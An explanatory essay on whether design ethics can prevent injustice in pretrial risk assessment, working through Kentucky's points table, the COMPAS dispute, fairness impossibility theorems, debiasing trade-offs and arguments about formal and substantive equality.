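# Design ethics and its limits: why injustice can persist when a tool is built to avoid bias

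## What design ethics promises, and how a risk score works

Design ethics is the attempt to prevent technological harm through the choices people make while building a tool. An engineer practises design ethics by retraining a hiring program after finding that it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. So does a university that asks computer science students to consider whom their code might hurt. The approach starts from the sensible observation that many harms begin with decisions about data or code, and that engineers can change those decisions.

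Design ethics spread fast in the late 2010s, after the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of millions of Facebook users and the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in an algorithm that criminal courts used. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) surveys the response. By 2019 researchers had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI worldwide, most of them built on the same few ideals, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. A crowdsourced list of university courses on technology ethics had more than 300 entries. The organisation Data for Democracy helped write a kind of Hippocratic oath for data scientists, with 20 principles that included "I will respect human dignity". Developers could also work through the checklists in the Ethical OS Toolkit or run a fairness toolkit such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. Fairness toolkits are software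 that compares a model's results for different groups and offers ways to even them out. They make the most definite promise, because an engineer can run the test, see a number, and change the model until the number improves.

### The critics' claim

Green objects that a tool can pass such tests and still leave an injustice in place. His example is the risk assessment used in criminal courts, a statistical score that estimates how likely police are to rearrest a person, or how likely the person is to miss court. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) wrote that even a risk assessment that scores perfectly on accuracy and fairness can reinforce injustice "by legitimizing unjust practices and hindering more structural criminal justice reforms".

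This claim is about what can happen even when the engineers succeed completely, so it differs from Green's complaints in the same essay about vague principles and weak enforcement. He cites a small experiment in which researchers showed software engineers the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest scientific society in the field, and saw no effect on their behaviour. The remedy for those problems would be more design ethics, with stricter codes and penalties for breaking them, but that would not remove a harm that remains after everyone has complied.

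To explain where such a harm could come from, Green draws on science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Scholars in the field treat a tool as one part of a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who use the tool, the rules and incentives they work under, and the institutions around them. The same software can have quite different effects in two such systems. An engineer who works only on the software leaves most of the system unchanged. Green adds that the way of thinking behind tech ethics, his broader term for these efforts, leads people to debate how to build a technology well but seldom whether to build it.

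Ethicists often reply that critics like Green caricature their discipline, which is far richer than a corporate code. Green partly agrees. He distinguishes "ethics-in-theory" from "tech-ethics-in-practice" and aims his criticism at the practice. In the 2021 article he also accepts that better design decisions can do good. How much they can achieve remains in dispute, and it is hard to judge without considering a particular tool and institution.

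### From arrest to the bail decision

When police in the United States arrest someone and book them into jail, a judge soon decides where that person will wait for trial. The judge can let the defendant go home, sometimes under conditions such as supervision, or can order detention. Money bail is an intermediate option that allows release on condition of a payment or a financial guarantee. The economist Alex Albright (2025) writes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will ensure public safety and the defendant's return to court. Judges therefore have to guess how the defendant will behave, and they tend to decide within minutes.

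*Who decides?* (Lisa Camner McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested him in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, and the judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial, whereas a defendant with $7,500 would have gone home under the same order.

People awaiting trial make up about two-thirds of the inmates in American jails. They account for 95 percent of the growth in the jail population over two decades, according to 2018 figures that Albright quotes.

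Detention also changes how cases end. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones can't easily show this, because judges tend to jail people who face stronger evidence or have longer records. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) instead used the way courts assign cases. Defendants come before bail judges more or less at random, and some judges detain more readily than others, so one of two similar people may be jailed and the other released by chance. Any later difference between them is probably an effect of detention. The economists found that detention makes conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. They think jail weakens a defendant's bargaining position, which is plausible for someone who expects to lose a job next week and hears that a plea would end the case.

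The same study also found benefits from detention, which reduced crime before trial and missed court dates but had no detectable effect on future crime. Releasing everyone would therefore lead to some extra offences and absences, but jailing defendants freely leads some to plead guilty who would not have done so if released. Judges could reduce both harms if they could tell more reliably who would offend or abscond, and risk scores are meant to help them do that.

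### Kentucky's points table

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976. Albright reprints the full version used from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, which the state's pretrial services agency built from its own court data.

The method is ordinary statistics. As The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, sets out, developers begin with something like a very large spreadsheet. Each row is a past defendant. Some columns hold facts such as the number of earlier arrests, and one column holds the outcome that the developers want to predict, which in Kentucky was a rearrest or a missed court date. Regression, a standard technique for fitting a formula to data, estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the chance of that outcome when the other facts stay the same. Developers can then express the estimates as whole-number points, so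 that an official can work out a score by hand:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Each x is 1 if a risk factor applies to the defendant and 0 if it does not, and each w is the number of points for that factor. Kentucky's twelve factors were these:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
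| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
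| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Scores ranged from 0 to 24, with 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Some factors needed a lot of checking. To verify an address, for example, officers had to use the defendant's phone to reach at least five people who could confirm it. "Means of support" was defined broadly to include students, pensioners, people on disability benefits and anyone living with a person who supported them.

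Police have arrested Ruth, an invented defendant, for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. She has a full-time job. She moved to the area four months ago, which adds 2 points to her score. Another shoplifting charge against her is still pending, which adds 7. Some years ago she missed a court date in a misdemeanor case, which adds 2, and the case ended in a conviction, which adds 2 more. Nothing else in the table applies, so her total is 13, the top of the moderate band. If she lost her job and had no other support, she would score 14 and be high risk.

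More than half of Ruth's points come from the pending case, an accusation that no court has yet decided. Kentucky revised its scoring on 18 March 2011. Among several other differences, Kentucky had previously given a pending case 5 points and a missed court date 4, and had asked whether anyone would come to court with the defendant or sign a bond. If someone had agreed to do either for Ruth, she would have scored 11 on that version, also a moderate result under the bands used then.

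A pretrial officer collected the answers in an interview at the jail and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The defendant was not on the call. The officer described the charges and the alleged incident and could give the risk level, so a judge in Ruth's case might hear "moderate" but would not hear "13". In June 2011, state legislators required officers to tell the judge the risk level. They also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, though judges could override this recommendation by giving a brief reason.

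Austin, Ocker and Bhati (2010), in *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation*, tested the older 13-question version and found that its three risk levels were strongly associated with defendants' missed hearings and new arrests.

### What reformers expected

Supporters of risk assessment expected it to reduce both judges' bias and jailing. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, shows that many political opponents shared these hopes. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessments. They wanted release to depend on risk instead of wealth, and they wanted more people released. Conservative and liberal states adopted risk scores with the same aims, and both criminal defence organisations and prosecutors supported them. Arnold Ventures,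 the philanthropy behind a nine-factor tool called the Public Safety Assessment, hoped for a system that "dramatically reduces the use of pretrial detention" and thought that objective information might offset some of judges' biases. New Jersey's attorney general called the state's risk assessment one of the most critical innovations behind its bail reform.

Pretrial risk assessments spread quickly. About 10 percent of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used one in 2013, and 25 percent did by 2017. A 2019 scan of 91 jurisdictions found them in more than two-thirds.

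There were decent grounds for optimism. Anyone can inspect Kentucky's table and argue about the 7 points for a pending case, while a prejudice in a judge's mind can't be inspected and corrected this way. Some private companies, however, keep their formulas secret. Albright cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no change in crime.

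Still, a jurisdiction could get one of these benefits without the other. A prediction ranks defendants by risk but, as Albright points out, does not determine how many of them to jail. A county could use a fair ranking to detain the riskiest tenth of defendants or the riskiest half. Developers can work on bias in the score, but the size of the jail population depends on how legislators and judges use it, and Kleinberg's simulation left out the judges.

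### Three questions

Arguments about risk assessment tend to run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the score biased?
- Are the decisions that judges make with it just?
- Does its adoption help or hinder wider reform?

An earlier version of Kentucky's pretrial risk tool rated 7.9 percent of Black defendants and 7.8 percent of white defendants as high risk, according to *Race & Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a summary of the figures on the Washington State courts' website. It rated a somewhat larger share of white defendants as low risk, 53.3 percent compared with 49.0 percent of Black defendants. The similar high-risk rates offer some reassurance about bias, but they don't show whether the label was equally accurate for both groups. Statisticians also have several definitions of fairness, which can conflict.

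Even if the score were free of bias by any definition, Ruth could still face bail of $1,000 and stay in jail because she did not have the money, while another defendant with 13 points paid and left. The points table does not cause that difference, so an engineer who tested the table for fairness would not find it.

Reform is slower and more political. A state that adopts a risk score may use it to end money bail, as Harris and Paul intended. But its legislators may instead come to see the jail as scientifically run and lose interest in changing it further, which is roughly what Green means by legitimation. No one can tell from an audit of the score which of these will happen.

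The answers also depend on what a person thinks justice requires. In the 2020 paper, Green openly judges reforms by whether they attack the structural causes of incarceration, an aim he takes from the prison abolition movement, which wants to build up other institutions over a long period until society no longer needs prisons. By that measure, a tool that cut the jail population by a tenth might count as a failure if it made it harder for the remaining nine-tenths to challenge their detention. Someone who believes in formal equality, which means treating people alike when they are alike on the measured criterion, could call the same tool a success if it treated people with equal scores equally. Someone who believes in substantive equality, which means comparable outcomes or standing for groups in unequal circumstances, would ask who was still in jail. A prosecutor might care most about the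 offences that detention had prevented. Green concedes in his 2018 essay that such normative questions have no intrinsically correct answer and that people must settle them through deliberation and debate, and this applies to his own standard too.

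## What a fairness test guarantees

The argument over bias in risk scores became public in May 2016, when ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a score that Northpointe sold to courts across the United States. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

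The main article, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, contrasted two defendants. Brisha Borden, who is Black, had a high score but had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, who is white, had a low score and was by then serving an eight-year prison term for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Two cases can't show a pattern, so the reporters also tested the score on the county's records.

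For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To compare errors, it used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

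| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because it tended to make opposite errors for the two groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

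Northpointe, now Equivant, re-analysed the data, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. Both sides calculated their figures correctly, but Northpointe based its argument on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. It argued that a judge who relied on the label would therefore not be misled about either group.

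### Calibration and the error rates

Each column of such a table comes from four counts. True positives (TP) are people with a high-risk label and a new arrest. False positives (FP) have the label but no new arrest, false negatives (FN) have a new arrest despite a low-risk label, and true negatives (TN) have a low-risk label and no new arrest. The disputed measures are then:

false positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

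false negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

positive predictive value: PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again, because it is the chance that such a person will be labeled high-risk anyway. A judge who sees a high-risk label needs the positive predictive value, the chance that a person with that label will be arrested again.

Calibration extends the judge's concern to every score. A score is calibrated if, for each value s,

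P(new arrest | score = s, group A) = P(new arrest | score = s, group B)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had a similar positive predictive value for both groups at every "high risk" cutoff of 4 or above.

The Kentucky figures of 7.9 and 7.8 percent relate to a different test, statistical parity, which requires that equal shares of each group be labeled high-risk. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that a court might have to jail women who pose no danger to detain men and women in equal proportions.

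An invented example shows how a calibrated score can have very unequal error rates. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and their base rates of new arrest are 50 percent and 30 percent. The score has only two labels. "High" means a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and "low" means 20 percent, in both groups. If h is the share of a group with the high label and p is its base rate, then

0.6h + 0.2(1 − h) = p, so h = (p − 0.2) / 0.4

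This gives 75 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B, and the counts follow.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Group A, low | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Group B, high | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Group B, low | 150 | 600 | 750 |

In group A, 300 of the 500 people with no new arrest have the high label, a false positive rate of 60 percent. In group B, 100 of 700 do, a rate of about 14 percent. The false negative rates are 10 percent in group A (50 of 500) and 50 percent in group B (150 of 300). Each label corresponds to the same rate of new arrests in both groups, but among people with no new arrest, those in group A are about four times as likely to be labeled high risk.

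### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that this is unavoidable, using an identity that takes a few lines to derive. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

By the definition of PPV, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positives are also a share FPR of the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. Setting the two expressions for FP equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

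FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. For group B it is 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5, which is about 0.14. ProPublica's counts fit the formula too.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the middle term is the same for both groups and the first term differs. Their false positive and false negative rates then can't both be equal unless the score never mislabels anyone as high risk. With rearrest rates of 51 and 39 percent, the score therefore couldn't meet both Northpointe's definition of fairness and ProPublica's. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) still treats this conflict as established.

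Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that give probabilities instead of labels. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance.
- People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
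- People who will not have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. In each group, let p be the base rate, y the average score of people who will have a new arrest, and x the average score of those who will not. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the score separates the two kinds of people without error and x/(1 − y) is undefined.

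Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of estimating probabilities, so a judge who estimated them by intuition would face the same limit.

ProPublica inferred from the unequal errors that the score was defective. These results weaken that inference, because a well-calibrated score would show the same pattern. The errors can still do harm. Suppose each higher-risk label in Broward County had added ten days in jail. Among people with no later arrest, Black defendants would have spent an average of 4.5 extra days in jail and white defendants 2.3. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black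 defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Passing either kind of test can also mean very little. A developer could give everyone in group A a score of 50 percent and everyone in group B a score of 30 percent. If those were the groups' actual rates, the scores would be calibrated, yet they would treat people purely as members of their group. Equal error rates are just as easy to reach, because a tool that labels every defendant high risk has a false positive rate of 100 percent in every group.

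The rates also depend on whom police arrest. If police arrested another 1,000 people from group A, all correctly labelled low risk with a 20 percent chance of a new arrest, the group's false positive rate would drop from 60 to 23 percent, even though no one already in jail would be better off.

### What debiasing gives up

Engineers can still choose which inequality to reduce. Their simplest option is to drop inputs. Stephanie Wykstra (2018), in *What is "Fair"?*, reports that no criminal justice algorithm uses race as an input, but some use inputs that vary closely with race, such as criminal history. Leaving those out makes forecasts less accurate. Berk and colleagues explain that, as a result, more people are jailed unnecessarily and more people become victims of those whom a better forecast would have kept in jail.

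Ignoring group membership can hurt the group that seems to need protection. In Broward County, ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same label. The label therefore overstated the risk from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

A developer can also adjust an input instead of dropping it. The basic method is to estimate the average difference by race in an input such as prior arrests, then subtract that difference. Combinations of inputs can still contain some information about race, and the subtraction also removes information that helped predict the outcome.

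Reweighting changes the training data. In the example, a developer could give less weight to group A's new arrests and more to group B's until both groups appeared to have a base rate of 40 percent. The model would then learn from data in which the groups were equally risky, although 50 percent of actual defendants in group A and 30 percent in group B would still have new arrests, so the labels would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Berk and his co-authors want anyone proposing such a trade-off to quantify it, for instance by stating how many more armed robberies would go unanticipated.

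Separate cut-offs use the same score but set a different threshold for "high risk" for each group. A court might set the threshold at 7 for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases, because even a small departure from equal PPV allows a wide range of error rates. The objection is that two people with the same estimated risk would get different labels because of their race. Wykstra quotes a team of Stanford researchers who call it "a violation of the fundamental tenet of equal treatment" to give white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants.

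Meeting a fairness definition can also increase crime. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to find, for each of three fairness definitions, the cut-offs that best protected public safety while detaining 30 percent of defendants. Compared with a rule designed only for safety, the fair rules jailed some low-risk defendants, and the defendants they released committed more violent crime.

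Engineers can also alter finished predictions at random. Suppose an engineer randomly picks 571 of group A's 750 high-risk people and relabels them as low-risk. The group's false positive rate falls to 14 percent, equal to group B's, and people still labeled high-risk have the same 60 percent chance of a new arrest. But the false negative rate rises from 10 to 79 percent, and the chance of a new arrest among group A's low-risk people rises from 20 to 48 percent. Chouldechova calculated that, in the Broward data, matching the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would also raise the false negative rate for Black defendants, to around 70 percent.

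*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proved that engineers who want to keep calibration can equalise only one kind of error between groups. It also proved that any algorithm that does so is no better than taking an existing one and randomising some of its predictions.

None of these methods determines which group's treatment should become the standard. If Black defendants serve longer terms than white defendants, a court can equalise the terms by shortening those of Black defendants or lengthening those of white defendants, and both results pass the test. Berk and colleagues suggest that someone worried about mass incarceration might choose the shorter terms for everyone, but that preference has to come from outside the fairness definition.

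### Defendants with no recorded outcome

All these calculations assume that the outcome data are complete. If a judge jails Ruth until her trial, she can't miss court or pick up a new charge on the street, so the developers have no valid record of what she would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It would not matter if judges jailed people at random, but they also respond to things the data leave out, such as a relative who turns up in court. The defendants they release may therefore be safer than detained defendants with identical records.

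The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull got around this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) by studying New York City, where courts assign bail judges almost at random. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would give the misconduct rate for all defendants, where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. No judge does, but some come close, and the economists extrapolate from them. For example, if misconduct among released defendants were 24 percent for judges who release 70 percent of people, 27 percent for those who release 80 percent and 30 percent for those who release 90 percent, a straight line would put the rate for everyone at 33 percent. They make this estimate separately by race, and use the same technique to estimate how misconduct varies with an algorithm's recommendations.

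They applied it to 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 268 judges. Their algorithm did not use race. When set to release 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual rate, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points. With a simpler model, closer to the risk scores that courts use, the gap was 6.7 points. Using only released defendants would have understated the gap by 1.2 points, so missing outcomes mattered little for the measurement.

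The economists call the 7.9-point gap discrimination. Their measure is a weighted average of the racial gaps in the two error rates, and it deliberately includes disparities that come from accurate prediction. They estimate that 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. With base rates that far apart, a calibrated score would be expected to show some gap, so a reader who prefers calibration could accept all the numbers and still not call the gap discrimination. Only part of the gap was statistically clear. The algorithm favoured white defendants among those who would commit misconduct, but the difference among those who would not was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

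*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) later traced the gap to the inputs. A standard model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8 percent) higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Black defendants were, for example, more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who noticed something similar as a public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that she could infer little from three past arrests on a Black defendant's record, but three on a white man's record suggested to her that he was "really bad news".

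The economists therefore measured how each input differed by race among people with equal misconduct potential, and subtracted only that difference. The resulting model had no gap in scores, and its prediction error was about 12 percent lower than the standard model's. The economists describe this result as a rare "free lunch". The lower error came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduced it by about 12.5 percent, and the racial adjustment then raised it slightly. The new model also has to use a defendant's race to make the adjustment, which may expose a court to a legal claim of unequal treatment. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the model will generally remain biased by at least one other definition.

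### Arrests in place of crimes

The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters to the court. Courts want to know who will commit a crime or flee, but their data use arrests and missed hearings as proxy labels. Police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend without being caught.

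If police missed offenders equally often in every group, the comparison between groups would be less precise but not biased. Suppose instead that police catch everyone who reoffends in group A but only three-quarters of those who do in group B. Group B's 300 new arrests then represent 400 reoffenders. Of the 250 people labeled high-risk in group B, 200 reoffend, so the label means an 80 percent chance of reoffending in group B and 60 percent in group A. An analyst with only the arrest records would find a rate of 60 percent in both groups and certify the score as calibrated.

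Choosing a different label can reduce the problem. Wykstra notes that many tools predict arrest for any offence, including minor and drug offences, and that some scholars would prefer to predict arrest for violent crime. That label would fit the law better, since Bao and colleagues point out that flight and violent crime are among the few concerns that justify pretrial detention. But they also cite evidence that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varies with the offender's race. Missed hearings are a poor measure of flight because people miss court when they can't get time off work or have no transport, and these difficulties are more common among poorer defendants.

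The COMPAS data have further faults. ProPublica followed people for two years, although many cases closed sooner and an arrest after that point is no longer pretrial misconduct. Bao and her co-authors also report a mistake described in Matias Barenstein's *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The reporters dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This inflated the rearrest rate and would make a higher-risk label look more predictive than it was. It probably distorted the two error rates less, because analysts calculate each of them within a single outcome group. Researchers have nevertheless used the dataset as a standard benchmark for new debiasing methods and treated its recorded outcomes as accurate.

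Statisticians can test how far their conclusions would change under different assumptions about undetected crime, and researchers in other fields ask people directly about offences that never led to arrest. A court cannot use either approach to find out which of its own defendants reoffended. The New York method has the same problem, because it still measures misconduct by missed hearings or new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black offenders than white ones, a Black and a white defendant who would behave identically can have different "misconduct potential", and an algorithm that passes the economists' test may still give the Black defendant the higher score.

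## Why an accurate prediction can carry past injustice forward

Better records of crime would remove the errors that policing puts into a risk score, but any real differences between groups would remain. Green therefore distinguishes two causes of racial disparity in scores, both of which can be present in the same dataset. Human bias occurs when the data are inaccurate, for example because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and the records exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend. Population inequity occurs when Black defendants do reoffend more often, which Green attributes to housing segregation, the war on drugs, underfunded schools and other forms of discrimination.

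Differences in offending and differences in policing are hard to tell apart in arrest records. Groups A and B from the earlier example have 1,000 defendants each, with 500 new arrests in group A and 300 in group B. Perhaps 500 people in each group committed a new crime, and police caught all of them in group A but only 300 in group B. Or perhaps 500 people in group A and 300 in group B committed a new crime, and police caught them all. The arrest records could be identical in both cases, and so would any score that developers built from them.

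Which explanation fits better depends on the offence. Mayson notes in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate but police arrest Black people for it far more often, which is human bias in Green's sense. For murder and robbery, the Black arrest rate in 2017 was about seven times the white rate. Some criminologists think arrests for violence mostly reflect real differences in offending, but Mayson takes no position on this. She adds that where offending rates do differ, the differences depend on people's circumstances and are not evidence of an innate tendency to commit crime. White men, for example, commit most high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance.

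Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, objects that researchers treat arrest records as fixed attributes of individuals when the records describe how police deal with different groups. This objection is strong against a score that predicts arrest for any offense. Mayson proposes predicting something closer to the harm that matters, or not predicting if no trustworthy data exist. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did something like this when it concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

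### A score that is never wrong

In his main argument, Green sets human bias aside and imagines a risk assessment that perfectly predicts who will reoffend, based on a true record of crime. The table shows its results if the base rates of 50 and 30 percent are rates of actual offending, alongside the results of the imperfect but calibrated score from the earlier example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
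| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will commit a new crime if released | 500 | 300 |
| High risk on the imperfect score | 750 | 250 |
| High risk on the perfect score | 500 | 300 |
| False positives on the perfect score | 0 | 0 |
| False negatives on the perfect score | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is calibrated, and its error rates are equal across the groups because they are all zero. It avoids the conflict between fairness tests that Chouldechova and Kleinberg's team identified, since perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to their theorems. But it still labels 500 people in group A and 300 in group B as high risk. If a high-risk label leads to jail, more people from group A go to jail, and Green thinks this punishes them for the conditions that discrimination forced on them.

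To reach the conclusion that this is unjust, the argument needs five premises:

1. The groups really do offend at different rates.
2. Injustice caused the difference.
3. Courts detain the people whom the score labels high risk.
4. Detention seriously harms them.
5. A state acts unjustly when it imposes such a harm more heavily on one group because of a disadvantage that injustice produced.

The unequal labels follow arithmetically from the first premise. The rest of the argument depends on the second, third and fourth premises, which are factual claims that could be true in one county and false in another. Green supports the second with research on segregation and schooling, but he doesn't estimate how much of the difference past injustice explains. If group A's base rate would also have been 30 percent without past injustice, 200 of its 500 high-risk defendants would not have been about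 to commit a crime, although nobody could say which 200. If injustice explained only half the gap, the number would be 100.

The fifth premise is a moral one, and most of the disagreement is about it. Mayson states a version of it in a footnote as a possible reason for abandoning crime prediction altogether, but doesn't endorse it. Someone could accept every fact in Green's account and still reject the premise because they believe the state owes protection to the next victim, whatever made the offender dangerous. They could also agree that the state should repair the schools.

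In the example, moving from the imperfect score to the perfect one shrinks the difference in high-risk labels from 500 people to 200, and 300 people in group A are no longer wrongly labeled high-risk. Green accepts that a perfect score might help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge would otherwise stereotype, but his argument is about the remaining difference of 200 people.

One fairness test would still detect them. Statistical parity requires a score to label equal shares of each group high risk, and the perfect score fails it. But an engineer could make the score pass only by adding mistakes. To label 400 people in each group high risk, the score would have to call 100 future offenders in group A low risk and 100 harmless people in group B high risk.

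### Formal and substantive equality

Green also reads the impossibility theorems as proof that formal equality is certain to produce substantive inequality in an unequal society. He treats calibration as a kind of formal equality, because people with the same risk get the same score whatever their race. He treats equal error rates as a kind of substantive equality, because they keep mistaken predictions from burdening one group more than another.

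American courts have faced a similar conflict in a case that involved no algorithm. A Georgia court sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He appealed with statistics showing that the state imposed the death penalty disproportionately when the defendant was Black and the victim was white. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the appeal because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The court also accepted some variation between similar cases as a consequence of discretion. Green hopes that risk scores, which exist to reduce discretion, will make this defence harder to use. He admits that statistics may not persuade judges, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing after ProPublica published its figures.

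Green's reading is helpful as a description of two ideas of fairness, but it has two weak points as a proof, both in the step from a statistic to a theory of equality.

Calibrated scores can still differ between equally risky people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. But a Black applicant with a secure income in a poor area gets a worse score than a white applicant in a richer area who is just as likely to repay.

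Mayson's classification avoids this problem. She groups calibration with the measures of disparate impact, the legal term for a rule's unequal effects on different groups, because analysts check calibration by comparing results across groups. She places a different rule, that two people with the same statistical risk must get the same score, under disparate treatment, which concerns how a decision-maker handles each person. Green disagrees in a footnote, arguing that calibration follows the logic of disparate treatment and that Mayson acknowledges the link. Calibration and equal scores for equal risk often occur together in practice, since a score that uses all the available information well will usually be calibrated. But the bank example shows that one can hold without the other, so Mayson's classification is more exact.

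The other weak point is equal error rates. Green's own perfect score has them, and he says it would still reproduce racial inequality, so they can't be enough for substantive equality in his sense. His conclusion doesn't really depend on the theorems either. A perfect score labels people in each group in proportion to the group's base rate, and the average of any calibrated score within a group equals that base rate, so groups with different base rates will get different scores on average. The fifth premise addresses whether that difference is unjust.

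In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) now classes both calibration and equal error rates as formal, because each applies only to the moment of decision. He also defines substantive equality more broadly, as the removal of social hierarchies in which some groups treat others as inferior.

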